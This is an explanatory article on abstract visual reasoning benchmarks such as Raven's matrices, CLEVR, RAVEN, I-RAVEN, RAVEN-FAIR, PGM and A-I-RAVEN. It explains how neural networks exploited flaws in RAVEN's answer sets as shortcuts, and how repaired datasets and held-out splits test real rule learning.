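# Benchmarks of abstract visual reasoning and the shortcuts machines use to solve them

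## What these tests ask, and what counts as a shortcut

Abstract visual reasoning benchmarks are sets of picture problems with known answers that researchers use to compare how well machines find a rule and apply it. The pictures are deliberately simple, such as squares, lines, or a few plain solids on a grey floor, so that most of the difficulty lies in working out how the shapes relate, not in recognising them. The two main designs are matrix puzzles and scene questions. Matrix puzzles, which come from human intelligence testing, require the solver to supply the missing drawing in a grid. Scene questions are written in English about a computer-rendered picture and take several steps to answer. A high score on either is evidence of reasoning only if a machine cannot reach it some other way, and on several of these benchmarks machines could do so.

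### A puzzle and a question

In one example puzzle, a three-by-three grid has small, medium and large light grey squares across its top row, in that order. The middle row has the same sequence in mid-grey. The bottom row has a small dark grey square, a medium dark grey square and an empty cell. The solver chooses the missing drawing from eight candidates below the grid. To do this, the solver should compare neighbouring cells in the top row, notice that size increases at each step while colour stays the same, check that the middle row behaves the same way, and apply both patterns to the bottom row. The missing drawing is a large dark grey square.

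The eight drawings in the grid are the context panels, the eight candidates are the answer panels, and the seven wrong candidates are distractors. Size and colour are attributes, which are properties of the drawn objects that a rule can govern. The intended rule is the relation the designers meant the solver to find and apply. Designers include some distractors to catch incomplete reasoning. For example, a solver who noticed the growing sizes but ignored colour might choose a large square in the wrong grey. The chance level, which is the accuracy expected from random guessing, is one in eight, or 12.5%.

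The best-known scene questions come from *CLEVR* (2016), by Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, whose images show cubes, spheres and cylinders in two sizes, two materials and eight colours. A scene might contain, from left to right, a small red rubber cube, a large blue metal cylinder, a small green rubber sphere, a large brown metal sphere and a small purple rubber cylinder. The question is how many rubber things are to the left of the big metal sphere. The first step is to find the large objects, which are the blue cylinder and the brown sphere. Both are metal, but only the brown one is a sphere. The objects to its left are the red cube, the blue cylinder and the green sphere. Two of these are rubber, so the answer is two. Each CLEVR question comes with a functional program, a sequence of elementary operations like these (filter, relate, count and so on) that a computer can run on a list of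 the objects to get the answer.

Chance levels in CLEVR vary with the type of question. A guesser gets about half of the size and yes-or-no questions right, a third of the shape questions, and 12.5% of the colour questions. A score of 50% is therefore well above chance on colour questions but no better than chance on size questions.

### Raven's test and how people solve it

The psychologist John C. Raven devised matrix puzzles in the 1930s, while studying with the geneticist and psychiatrist Lionel Penrose, for research into the hereditary and environmental causes of intellectual disability. The research meant testing parents and children at home, at school and at work. Some of the adults could not read and many of the workplaces were noisy, so Raven needed problems that used no words and required almost no explanation (Yang and Kunda, 2023, *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive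 Matrices*). He had also studied with Charles Spearman, who had noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others and attributed this to one general factor, *g*. Raven designed his puzzles to measure a component of *g* that Spearman called eductive ability, roughly the ability to make sense of something confusing.

Psychologists value the test mainly because its scores correlate with those of so many other tests. On maps that place strongly correlated tests close together, Raven's is near the centre with the other complex reasoning tests, and simpler verbal, numerical and spatial tests are around the edge. *Raven's is not a pure measure of general intelligence* (2015) disputes the stronger claim, made by some, that the test is a pure measure of *g*. In a pure measure, almost nothing specific to the test, and no narrower group of abilities, would contribute to the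 score, and the published evidence on this is very mixed. So even people's Raven's scores probably reflect, in part, skill specific to the test.

Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990), in *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, looked at what people actually do with the puzzles. They tracked the eye movements of twelve university students who talked aloud while working through 34 of Raven's problems. Five types of rule covered nearly all the problems in the advanced version of the test:

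- a value stays constant along a row, like colour in the example above;
- a value steps up or down, like size;
- two figures add or subtract to make the third;
- three values appear once each in a row;
- two values appear in a row, with nothing in the remaining cell.

The students found the rules one at a time, comparing pairs of neighbouring cells and stating each rule before looking for the next. On problems with two rules, they stated the first after about ten seconds and the second about ten seconds later. With three rules, the gap between statements grew to about 24 seconds, and the number of times the students' eyes swept a whole row or column rose to 25, from about 7 with a single rule. Much of the difficulty seems to lie in keeping track of several rules at once. Carpenter and colleagues wrote two computer simulations, one that performed like the median student and one that performed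 like the best. The better program could find more abstract relations and manage more goals at once in working memory.

The students also differed in how they used the answer panels. The stronger ones worked out what the missing drawing had to look like and then searched for it. The weaker ones sometimes scanned the answers before they had any rule, especially on hard problems. This is legitimate, but it makes the answers a source of information, which matters a great deal when the solver is a machine.

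People can score higher on these tests without reasoning much better. Barrett, Hill and colleagues (2018) point out in *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* that people who prepare too much can learn heuristics that work on the test without the general reasoning it is supposed to require. Raven's test became so well known that parallel versions of two of its three main forms appeared in 1998, out of concern about coaching and memorised answers. For a similar reason, under the standard instructions an examiner may tell a newcomer which answer to a practice item is correct but may never explain why.

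Neural networks can be trained on far more problems than a person could practise on. CLEVR alone supplies about 700,000 training questions with answers. Barrett and colleagues expect this preparation to be a more acute problem for networks than for people, because networks have a striking capacity to memorise and to exploit superficial statistics. They still think the tests can be informative if researchers carefully control how the test problems differ from the training problems. Yang and Kunda are more critical, calling it a big misuse of Raven's test to treat it as bare problem-solving and then make extravagant claims about what an AI system can do.

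### Defining a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the definition that best fits these cases. It sorts decision rules, meaning ways of getting from an input to an answer, by the tests they pass. Many rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples of the same kind, which is overfitting. A shortcut works on the training data and on test data drawn in the same way, but fails when the regularity it relies on is removed, while the intended solution keeps working.

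Geirhos and colleagues give the toy example of a small network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it fell to random guessing when the experimenters moved the shapes, because it had learned to use position instead of shape. The experimenters expected it to use shape, but nothing in the training pictures indicated that it should. They accept that the "intended" solution depends on what people have in mind, so whether a solution counts as a shortcut depends on what the test is for.

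The same thing can happen with matrix puzzles. Suppose every puzzle in a collection ran from small to large and from light to dark, like the one above, and no distractor was ever bigger or darker than the right answer. A machine could pick the biggest, darkest square on offer and score 100% without using the grid at all. Add a huge black square to the distractors and this machine fails, while a solver who reads the rows still gets it right. (The real flaw in RAVEN, a widely used matrix dataset, was subtler than this, but it too lay in the distractors.)

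The usual example of a shortcut is Hans, a horse that a Mr von Osten exhibited in Berlin in 1904. Hans tapped out the answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof. He answered strangers even when his owner was away, and some reputable scientists declared that he could think. A commission looked for deliberate tricks and found none. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes the experiments that settled the question. Pfungst showed Hans cards with numbers on them. Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 trials when nobody present did.

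Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans was right 89% of the time when he could see the questioner and 6% of the time when he could not. He wore the blinders in both cases, so their discomfort cannot explain the failures. Hans was relying on tiny movements. Questioners bent forward slightly after posing the problem and jerked their heads up a little when he reached the right number of taps. Hans failed when Pfungst suppressed these movements, and Pfungst could get any answer he liked by making them on purpose. Machine learning researchers now use the horse's name for models that get right answers from unintended cues. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) equates this usage with taking shortcuts. CLEVR, pronounced "clever", is also named after him.

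### Permitting a shortcut, using it, lacking the ability

"The model took a shortcut" tends to run together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim, about the data, is that the benchmark permits a shortcut. A researcher can establish this by finding one solver that scores clearly above chance even though it cannot be applying the intended rule.

The presence of a shortcut in the data doesn't show that a given model uses it. In the stars-and-moons example, location was available as a cue, but Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network (a common design for image recognition, which treats a pattern much the same wherever it appears) could not have used it. To show that a model uses a shortcut, researchers have to disrupt the regularity and see whether that model's answers change, as Pfungst did with Clever Hans by deliberately varying his own head movements.

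The strongest claim is that the model lacks the intended ability. Relying on a cue doesn't prove this, because the model might still be able to apply the rule when no cue is available. Pfungst at first wrote that if Hans failed when nobody knew the answer, the proper inference would be that the horse depended on some outside stimulus. A few pages later, he concluded without qualification that Hans could not count. He was very likely right, but only because Hans did no better than chance in reading, arithmetic and music once the cue was gone. One failed test would not have been enough to support that conclusion.

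Cognitive scientists distinguish competence from performance, following the linguist Noam Chomsky. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) defines competence as what a system knows and performance as what it does when prompted to show that knowledge. Babies apparently expect objects to fall, since they stare longer at an object floating in mid-air than at one resting on a surface, and they drop their toys because they control their hands poorly. Other failures persist under a fairer test. A chimpanzee cannot speak English, but this may be because it has the wrong vocal tract, so researchers taught one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. He learned some words but never acquired the grammar, which makes a lack of competence a much better explanation.

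Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, complain that people who study language models apply the distinction almost entirely in one direction, doubting the successes and taking the failures at face value. They cite a dispute over letter puzzles, in which a model must continue a pattern such as ABC becoming ABE. Models did well with the ordinary alphabet and worse with a scrambled one, and some researchers concluded that the models lacked a general capacity for analogy. Others replied that the scrambled version requires counting along the alphabet, which those models did badly without tools. Similarly, a model that misreads the shade of a square will fail the puzzle at the start of this section, however well it handles the rule.

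Geirhos and colleagues, by contrast, adapt Morgan's Canon, an old maxim from animal psychology, and advise against crediting a model with a high-level ability when shortcut learning would explain its results just as well. Both camps still judge a method by whether it generalises. For Millière and Rathkopf, a network can add even if it uses an algorithm that no human uses, but not if it only looks up memorised sums. A method unlike ours is therefore a shortcut only if it fails when the regularity it relies on is absent. The two camps disagree about what to presume when nobody has tested whether a method generalises. In that case, it seems reasonable to ask for evidence from whoever is making the claim, including the claim that a model cannot do something.

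### Four kinds of check

Researchers can test for a shortcut in the answer set by keeping the grid, building the distractors differently, and seeing whether a model's score falls. If it does, and the intended rule has stayed the same, the model was probably using information in the old distractors.

Test designers can use a held-out split, which keeps some combinations of rule and attribute out of the training data. A network might train on puzzles in which sizes grow and then be tested on puzzles in which colours darken step by step. Failure on such a split is harder to interpret, since the model could have learned a real but narrow version of the rule that covers only sizes.

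A partial-input test hides part of the input. The version for matrix puzzles is called the context-blind test, in which Barrett and colleagues trained a network on only the eight answer panels. Such a network should score 12.5%, which is chance, and the further it scores above that, the more information the panels contain about which answer is correct. A high score is good evidence that the benchmark allows a shortcut, but only indirect evidence that a model given the whole puzzle uses it.

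Finally, researchers can examine the rule or concepts behind an answer by having the model state its rule or by inspecting what it has recorded about the objects in the picture. This can reveal that a right answer rests on a wrong rule, even when the score doesn't show it. However, the rule a model states may not be the one that produced its answer.

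## How RAVEN's wrong answers gave away the right one

RAVEN is a set of 70,000 computer-generated matrix puzzles that Chi Zhang and colleagues released in 2019. People who tried it averaged 84.4%. Later that year a neural network called CoPINet reached 91.4%, which looked like better-than-human reasoning. Two research groups then independently found, at about the same time, that a network could score just as high when given only the eight answer panels, without the matrix.

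### How the generator builds a puzzle

Every panel in RAVEN has one of seven layouts: a single object in the centre, a two-by-two grid, a three-by-three grid, two objects side by side, two objects one above the other, one object inside another, or a small grid of objects inside a larger one. Five attributes describe what is in the panel, namely the number of objects and their position, type (meaning shape), size and colour (a shade of grey). Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025), in *I-RAVEN-X*, define the four rules that can govern an attribute:

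- Constant: the value stays the same along a row.
- Progression: the value rises or falls by one or two at each step.
- Arithmetic: the third panel's value is the sum or the difference of the first two.
- Distribute Three: the same three values appear in every row, shifted by one place each time.

These roughly match four of the five rule types that Carpenter and colleagues found in Raven's own test. RAVEN's puzzles average 6.29 rules each, against 1.37 in PGM, the dataset that Barrett and colleagues built, according to Małkiński and Mańdziuk's survey *Deep Learning Methods for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (2022). RAVEN's average is higher partly because four of its seven layouts have two components, such as a left and a right object, and each component follows its own rules, as Małkiński and Mańdziuk explain in *A-I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh* (2024). Researchers normally train on 42,000 of the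 puzzles, use 14,000 to decide when to stop training, and test on the remaining 14,000.

Because the program knows the value of every attribute, anyone can write a puzzle out as numbers. Camposampiero and colleagues do this with a puzzle that has one object per panel. Read the three numbers in each cell as codes for type, size and colour:

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 5, 5) | (6, 5, 5) | (4, 5, 5) |
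| (4, 3, 1) | (3, 3, 1) | (6, 3, 1) |
| (6, 1, 7) | (4, 1, 7) | ? |

Size and colour are constant along each row, so the missing object has size 1 and colour 7. Types 3, 4 and 6 each appear once per row, and the bottom row still lacks a 3, so the answer is (3, 1, 7).

### Seven near misses

A puzzle also needs seven wrong answers. If they differ too much from the right answer, a solver can eliminate most of them without understanding the rules. RAVEN's generator avoided this by copying the right answer and changing a single attribute to make each wrong one. Each wrong answer then breaks only one rule, and a solver has to find that rule to reject it.

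For the puzzle above, this method might produce the following answers:

| Answer | Attribute changed |
|---|---|
| (3, 1, 7) | none: this is the correct answer |
| (5, 1, 7) | type |
| (7, 1, 7) | type |
| (3, 2, 7) | size |
| (3, 4, 7) | size |
| (3, 1, 2) | colour |
| (3, 1, 5) | colour |
| (3, 1, 9) | colour |

In this example, a solver can find the answer without looking at the matrix by picking the most common value of each attribute among the answer choices. Type 3 appears six times, size 1 six times and colour 7 five times, and the choice that combines these values is correct.

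This pattern follows from how RAVEN generates its distractors. If the generator changes an attribute in *n* of the seven distractors, the correct value remains in the other 8 − *n* answers. Each wrong value appears only once, because two distractors with the same wrong value and everything else unchanged would be the same picture. The correct value therefore wins the vote whenever *n* is six or less, since it appears at least twice. The vote can fail only when all seven distractors change the same attribute, which produces a tie because every value appears once.

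Benny, Pekar and Wolf, in *Scale-Localized Abstract Reasoning*, present the same flaw as a graph. Draw a dot for each answer and a line between any two answers that differ in exactly one attribute. The correct answer sits in the middle with a line to every distractor. A distractor has a line to the correct answer and to any other distractor with the same attribute changed, so in the example the type and size distractors have two lines each and the colour distractors have three. Whoever picks the dot with the most lines gets the puzzle right. (The paper puts the correct answer's neighbours at eight, but with eight answers in all, it can have at most seven.)

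### Hiding the matrix

A network receives pixels rather than lists of attributes, with no instruction to take a vote. The context-blind test shows whether it would learn to take one from training alone. Barrett and colleagues ran this test on PGM when they introduced that dataset in 2018, and their network scored 22.4%. Zhang and colleagues released RAVEN the following year without running it.

When Benny and colleagues ran the missing test, a network that received only RAVEN's answer panels chose correctly 80.17% of the time, against a chance level of 12.5%. The same test on PGM gave 18.64%. A guesser who knew some of the answers and picked at random on the rest would need to know about 77% of them to match the RAVEN score, and about 7% to match the PGM score.

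Sheng Hu and colleagues, the other group that found the flaw, tried two different networks. In results collected by Małkiński and Mańdziuk, a context-blind ResNet, a standard design for image recognition, scored 71.9%. A context-blind CoPINet scored 94.2%, higher than the 91.4% that the ordinary CoPINet scored when it saw the whole puzzle. Because context-blind scores vary this much between networks, each is only a lower bound on what the answers reveal, and a better network may extract more from the same panels.

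Benny and colleagues accept a blind score slightly above 12.5%, because distractors have to resemble the correct answer to some degree to be challenging. PGM meets this standard, but RAVEN clearly doesn't.

### Comparing the answers or scoring them one by one

A network can take the vote only if it receives all eight answers together and can compare them before choosing. Some networks instead receive the matrix with one candidate in the empty cell and return a score for it. The researchers repeat this for all eight candidates and count the one with the highest score as the network's choice.

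A network that scores candidates one at a time can't count how often each attribute value appears among them. When it scores (3, 1, 7), its input doesn't include the other seven candidates. It could still exploit a regularity within single panels, such as a shade of grey that is correct unusually often, but it can't use the majority vote. WReN, the network that Barrett and colleagues designed for PGM, scores candidates this way, while CoPINet compares them. Before Benny and colleagues distinguished the two kinds of network, researchers had published results from both side by side as if they measured the same thing.

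CoPINet's designers had it compare the candidate answers because research on human problem-solving suggests that seeing right and wrong answers side by side helps people adapt to new problems, and they wanted a network that could do something similar. CoPINet turns each panel into a list of numbers and adds these up along the rows and columns, so that each way of completing the matrix has its own summary. Its contrast module then subtracts what the candidates have in common from each summary, leaving what sets each one apart. The network repeats this step and ranks the candidates.

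On RAVEN, the attributes the candidates share are more or less the right answer. In the example, subtracting (3, 1, 7) from each of the eight answers leaves nothing for the correct one and the single altered attribute for each distractor. The network would only have to learn to prefer the candidate with the smallest remainder. CoPINet's contrast module works on learned numbers rather than tidy attributes, so this only illustrates how CoPINet could have used the flaw. But when Benny and colleagues removed the module, so that no information could pass between the candidates, CoPINet's score on RAVEN fell from 91.4% to 18.4%.

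There was a hint of this in the original results, which Małkiński and Mańdziuk break down by layout. People did best with a single object in the centre (95.4%) and worse with two objects one above the other (81.8%), as one would expect, since the second layout has two sets of rules. CoPINet did better on the pair (99.7%) than on the single object (95.1%). A second object makes the reasoning harder, but it probably makes the vote more reliable, because the generator has more attributes to choose from and is less likely to change the same one repeatedly.

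### I-RAVEN: the answers as corners of a cube

Hu and colleagues repaired the dataset by changing how the program makes the answers and leaving the matrices as they were. Their version is called I-RAVEN, for Impartial-RAVEN. The program first picks three changes to the correct answer, for example type 3 to type 7, size 1 to size 2, and colour 7 to colour 5. Each change can be made or not, so the program then produces eight answers, one for each combination.

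The puzzle written out above in fact comes from I-RAVEN, and these are its real answers:

| | Colour 7 | Colour 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Type 3, size 1 | (3, 1, 7) | (3, 1, 5) |
| Type 3, size 2 | (3, 2, 7) | (3, 2, 5) |
| Type 7, size 1 | (7, 1, 7) | (7, 1, 5) |
| Type 7, size 2 | (7, 2, 7) | (7, 2, 5) |

Each type, size and colour appears exactly four times, so all three votes are tied. The graph doesn't identify the correct answer either, because its dots and lines form the corners and edges of a cube, so every answer has three neighbours. No comparison between the answers could single out the correct one, because the program would have produced the same eight panels if it had started from any other corner and made the reverse changes.

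Context-blind networks score close to chance on I-RAVEN. Małkiński and Mańdziuk list 12.2% for a ResNet, 12.2% for a network called SCL and 14.2% for CoPINet, and treat all three as random guessing. CoPINet may have done slightly better than that, since guessing on 14,000 puzzles would seldom land more than about half a percentage point from 12.5%. Any pattern it found must lie in the values themselves. Some sizes or shades, for instance, might appear in correct answers more often than they are used as replacements in wrong ones. Either way, the effect is tiny compared with 94.2%.

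### RAVEN-FAIR: answers that descend from other answers

The repair by Benny and colleagues, RAVEN-FAIR, keeps the idea of changing one attribute at a time but no longer makes every change to the correct answer. The program begins with a set that contains only the correct answer. It picks a member of the set at random, changes one of its attributes, checks that the result does not also solve the matrix, and adds it. It repeats this until there are eight answers. For the same puzzle, a run might go like this:

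| Round | Answer picked | Attribute changed | Answer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 7) | colour | (3, 1, 5) |
| 2 | (3, 1, 5) | size | (3, 2, 5) |
| 3 | (3, 2, 5) | type | (6, 2, 5) |
| 4 | (3, 1, 5) | type | (6, 1, 5) |
| 5 | (3, 2, 5) | colour | (3, 2, 4) |
| 6 | (3, 1, 7) | type | (4, 1, 7) |
| 7 | (6, 2, 5) | size | (6, 4, 5) |

The vote now produces a distractor, (3, 1, 5). Type 3 and size 1 still win, with four appearances each, but colour 5 appears five times and the correct colour, 7, only twice. Counting neighbours also fails, because the correct answer has two neighbours while four of the distractors have three.

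In another run the correct answer might rank first. The method relies on chance to vary the correct answer's place in the graph from puzzle to puzzle, whereas I-RAVEN makes all eight places identical. This is probably why some information about the correct answer survives. The context-blind network of Benny and colleagues scored 17.24% on RAVEN-FAIR, equivalent to knowing the answer to about one puzzle in twenty and guessing the rest.

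The likely source is the order in which answers join the set. The correct answer is there from the start, so the program can make a distractor from it in any of the seven rounds. The probability that it does so is 1 in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third, and so on. The expected number of distractors made directly from the correct answer is therefore 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/7, or about 2.6. The last distractor is linked only to the answer it was made from. The first distractor has as many links on average as the correct answer, so counting links cannot tell those two apart, but both tend to have more links than the later distractors. Links that arise by coincidence, which this calculation leaves out, blur the pattern. Someone who always chose a well-connected answer would still be right more than one time in eight.

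Małkiński and Mańdziuk recommend I-RAVEN for this reason, noting that the ResNet that scored 17.2% on RAVEN-FAIR without the matrix scored 12.5% on I-RAVEN. The difference is small for most purposes, since a network that scores 85% on RAVEN-FAIR is plainly using the matrix, but it is much harder to tell whether a network that scores 20% is using it.

### What happened to the scores

On I-RAVEN, CoPINet scored 46.1%, about half its result on RAVEN. Małkiński and Mańdziuk later retrained it and twelve other models, using the same settings for all thirteen, and it scored 43.2%. Benny and colleagues made the most informative comparison. They tested four networks, each in one version that compares the answers and another that scores each answer separately. The networks were ResNet, CoPINet, LEN (which looks for relations among groups of three panels) and their own MRNet (which examines the panels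 at three resolutions).

| Network | How it handles the answers | RAVEN | RAVEN-FAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | compares them | 72.5% | 24.5% |
| ResNet | scores them singly | 40.4% | 58.3% |
| CoPINet | compares them | 91.4% | 50.6% |
| CoPINet without contrast module | scores them singly | 18.4% | 36.5% |
| LEN | compares them | 72.9% | 51.0% |
| LEN | scores them singly | 29.9% | 50.9% |
| MRNet | compares them | 96.6% | 88.4% |
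| MRNet | scores them singly | 84.0% | 86.8% |

Every network that compares the answers does worse on RAVEN-FAIR, the repaired dataset, than on RAVEN, and every network that scores each answer separately does better. If RAVEN-FAIR were simply harder, both kinds should have done worse. The contrast is clearest for LEN, where comparing the answers added 43 points on RAVEN and almost nothing on RAVEN-FAIR.

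CoPINet is a less clear case, because its contrast module adds 14 points even on RAVEN-FAIR. The small leak that remains in that dataset probably can't explain the whole gain. Looking at the alternatives may help a network notice which attributes matter, much as some of the students in Carpenter and colleagues' study scanned the answers when they were stuck. A design that compares answers can therefore be legitimate, but its score means little if the set of answers gives away the correct one.

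The single-scoring networks probably improve because RAVEN's original distractors, which each break only one rule, are very hard to reject when judged one at a time. Many of the distractors in the repaired sets break two or three rules, so a solver who has found only some of the rules can reject more of them. In the RAVEN-style answer set above, a solver who knows only that the missing object must be type 3 is left with six candidates and a 17% chance of guessing correctly. In the I-RAVEN set, the same solver is left with four candidates and a 25% chance. Knowing the size as well raises these chances to 25% and 50%. This explanation fits WReN's scores in the survey by Małkiński and Mańdziuk, which rise from 14.7% on RAVEN to 23.8% on I-RAVEN.

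The repair therefore removed the cue and raised the score a network could get from partial understanding. A network that had been solving RAVEN by its rules should have scored at least as well after the repair. CoPINet lost 45 points on the same kind of matrices with the same rules, which is strong evidence that most of its original score came from the answer panels.

The results on the repaired puzzles are weaker evidence about what CoPINet can do. Małkiński and Mańdziuk, like Benny and colleagues, trained their networks from scratch on those puzzles, so their figures show what the design can learn when the cue is absent. They don't show how the network trained on the original RAVEN would have coped if someone had swapped its distractors at test time, which would be closer to Pfungst putting blinders on Hans. That network might have done even worse, because it had so little reason to learn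 the rules.

Despite the drop, CoPINet may be able to use the rules to some extent. Unlike Hans without his cue, it still did far better than chance, scoring 46.1%, and a different training method with more varied data later raised this to 57.1%. It must have used some information from the matrix, but we can't tell from the score alone whether it solved some puzzles completely or many of them partly. In *Object-Centric Differentiable Logic Networks for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Eren, Ezquerro and Özdenizci (2026) write that high scores "can arise from biases in the answer set", which is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

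The flaw in RAVEN's answer choices hid a large difference between SCL and CoPINet. SCL, a small network that completes the matrix with one candidate at a time, scored 91.6% on RAVEN, practically the same as CoPINet. On I-RAVEN, which removes the flaw, SCL's designers reported 95.0%, more than twice CoPINet's score. When Małkiński and Mańdziuk retrained SCL with their common settings, it scored 83.4%, still nearly double CoPINet's score.

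SCL's 95.0% on I-RAVEN is less impressive than it may sound beside the human average of 84.4%. The people answered puzzles with RAVEN's original distractors, which are harder to reject for anyone who has found only some of the rules. SCL also trained on 42,000 puzzles from the same generator, which paired rules with attributes in the same ways as in the test puzzles, so it never had to apply a rule to an attribute that had not followed that rule in training.

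## Matrix puzzles that hold back rules and attributes

A person who has seen squares grow darker step by step can recognise the same pattern in lines or circles. I-RAVEN can't test whether a network can do this, because its training puzzles include every pairing of rule and attribute. Barrett and colleagues designed PGM to test this, using splits that hold some combinations out of the training puzzles.

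### PGM's triples and regimes

PGM stands for Procedurally Generated Matrices. The program that makes the puzzles starts each one from a short list of triples, and each triple consists of a relation, a kind of object and an attribute. With [progression, shape, colour], for example, the shade of the shapes rises steadily along the rows or columns. PGM has five relations:

- progression: the value rises from panel to panel;
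- AND: the third panel has only what the first two share;
- OR: the third panel has everything found in either of the first two;
- XOR: the third panel has whatever is in exactly one of the first two;
- consistent union: the three panels draw on a common set, such as square, circle and triangle, in any order.

The objects are shapes and lines. Rules can govern the size, type, colour, position and number of the shapes, and the type and colour of the lines. Some combinations of rule, object and attribute make no sense, such as a progression of line types, so only 29 triples are usable. Each puzzle uses one to four of them. The program picks values that obey the triples and draws the panels. It can also vary the other attributes at random as a distraction, which makes the puzzles much harder. WReN, the network that Barrett and colleagues designed, scored 62.6% with these distractions and 78.3%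 without them.

Because the triples define a puzzle completely, the researchers could control exactly what a network met in training. They made eight versions of the dataset, called regimes, each with 1.2 million training puzzles, 20,000 validation puzzles and 200,000 test puzzles. The validation puzzles follow the same restrictions as the training puzzles. The test puzzles need whatever those restrictions leave out, so the gap between the two scores shows what the unfamiliar material costs. WReN's scores were as follows, in percent:

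| Regime | What training leaves out | Validation | Test | Test, if WReN also learns to name the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | nothing except the particular test pictures | 63.0 | 62.6 | 76.9 |
| Interpolation | every second shade and size | 79.0 | 64.4 | 67.4 |
| Attribute pairs | 4 of 20 pairs of attributes, for example rules on shape size and line colour in the same puzzle | 46.7 | 27.2 | 51.7 |
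| Triple pairs | 40 of 400 pairs of triples, for example a progression of shape size together with XOR on line colour | 63.9 | 41.9 | 56.3 |
| Triples | 7 of 29 triples, for example any progression of shape size | 63.4 | 19.0 | 20.1 |
| Line type | every rule on the type of line | 59.5 | 14.4 | 16.4 |
| Shape colour | every rule on the colour of shapes | 59.1 | 12.5 | 13.0 |
| Extrapolation | the upper half of the shades and sizes | 69.3 | 17.2 | 15.5 |

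Barrett and colleagues warn against comparing test scores between regimes, since some test sets may be harder than others for unrelated reasons. Validation scores also differ, and are high for interpolation and extrapolation partly because the training puzzles in those regimes use half as many shades and sizes.

WReN did best on values that lay between those it had seen in training. It could also combine, to some degree, triples it had seen only in separate puzzles, so it had not just memorised each combination. It did poorly on new triples, and it scored exactly at chance when no rule had governed shape colour in training. The context-blind network scored 22.4% on the neutral puzzles without seeing the grid, so WReN's four scores below 20% don't show that it got anything useful from the grid in those regimes.

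Some of these failures may come more from perception than from rules. The extrapolation puzzles use the same triples as the interpolation puzzles, and Barrett and colleagues suggest that WReN may have been unable to perceive shades and sizes outside the range it had trained on. It had trouble with size even on familiar material, solving 80.1% of the puzzles about the number of shapes but only 26.4% of those about their size.

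### Training a network to name the rule

The last column of the table comes from a second experiment. Barrett and colleagues had WReN answer twelve yes-or-no questions about each puzzle as well as choose a panel. Two of the questions are about objects, five about attributes and five about relations. For instance, a puzzle with a progression of shape colour should get a yes for "shape", "colour" and "progression". If a puzzle has several triples, the labels merge them into one list, so they indicate which objects, attributes and relations are present but not which relation goes with which attribute.

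This helped most where the test puzzles recombined familiar triples. The score on attribute pairs nearly doubled, from 27.2% to 51.7%. It made almost no difference for new triples or for attributes that no rule had governed in training. WReN did learn the training rules better, with validation scores rising from 63.4% to 80.0% for held-out triples and from 69.3% to 93.6% for extrapolation, but the improvement didn't carry over to the test.

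When WReN got all twelve answers right, it chose the correct panel 87.4% of the time, compared with 34.8% when it got any wrong. The gap was widest for the relation. WReN chose the correct panel 86.8% of the time when it identified the relation and 32.1% when it didn't. This is consistent with WReN using the relation to find the answer, but a hard puzzle could also cause both mistakes.

### Later networks on PGM

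Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2025), in *Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks*, list scores for seven later networks, including their own, PoNG. As of May 2025, these networks had largely solved the regimes on which WReN had done fairly well, with best scores of 99.1% on neutral, 91.6% on interpolation, 93.7% on attribute pairs and 97.7% on triple pairs.

The other four regimes remained hard. The best scores were 48.8% on held-out triples, 39.3% on extrapolation, 30.1% on line type and 16.9% on shape colour, and no single network led on all four. DRNet, which merges the outputs of two image encoders, led on held-out triples but scored only 13.1% on shape colour, despite its 99.1% on the neutral puzzles. *Johnny* (2025), which introduces another network for these puzzles, likewise reports great progress on interpolation and calls the harder kinds of generalization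 an open challenge. Eren and colleagues write that even networks with near-perfect scores on familiar puzzles fall to near chance on extrapolation and the two held-out attribute regimes. That is fair for shape colour but somewhat overstates the drop on extrapolation, where the best score was 39.3%.

### A-I-RAVEN's formula

PGM takes a lot of compute to use because each of its eight regimes has 1.42 million puzzles, and most researchers moved to the much smaller RAVEN and its repaired versions. These had no comparable held-out splits, so Małkiński and Mańdziuk provided them in A-I-RAVEN (Attributeless-I-RAVEN), which has ten regimes of 70,000 puzzles each.

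Write ℛ for the set of I-RAVEN's four rules. Write R(a, s) for the rules that may govern attribute *a* in split *s*. In I-RAVEN, R(a, s) = ℛ for every attribute and every split. In A-I-RAVEN, a held-out attribute has one assigned rule *r*, and

- R(a, training) = R(a, validation) = {r};
- R(a, test) = ℛ − {r}.

A held-out attribute follows a single rule in training and any rule in ℛ except that one at test. All other attributes can follow any rule in ℛ in both training and test.

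In the four primary regimes, *r* is Constant and the held-out attribute is colour, size, type or position. Position includes number, since adding objects to a panel also changes which places are occupied. Three more regimes hold out two attributes, again with Constant as the training rule. The last three hold out colour but replace Constant with Progression, Arithmetic or Distribute Three.

Take A/Color, the regime that holds out colour. The example puzzle from I-RAVEN in the previous section could appear in its training set, because the colours in that puzzle stay the same along each row. A test puzzle might look like this, with the numbers again standing for type, size and colour:

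| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 5, 2) | (6, 5, 3) | (4, 5, 4) |
| (4, 3, 5) | (3, 3, 6) | (6, 3, 7) |
| (6, 1, 1) | (4, 1, 2) | ? |

The types and sizes are the same as before, but the colour now rises by one at each step, so the answer is (3, 1, 3). The network's training included rising sizes but never a rising colour.

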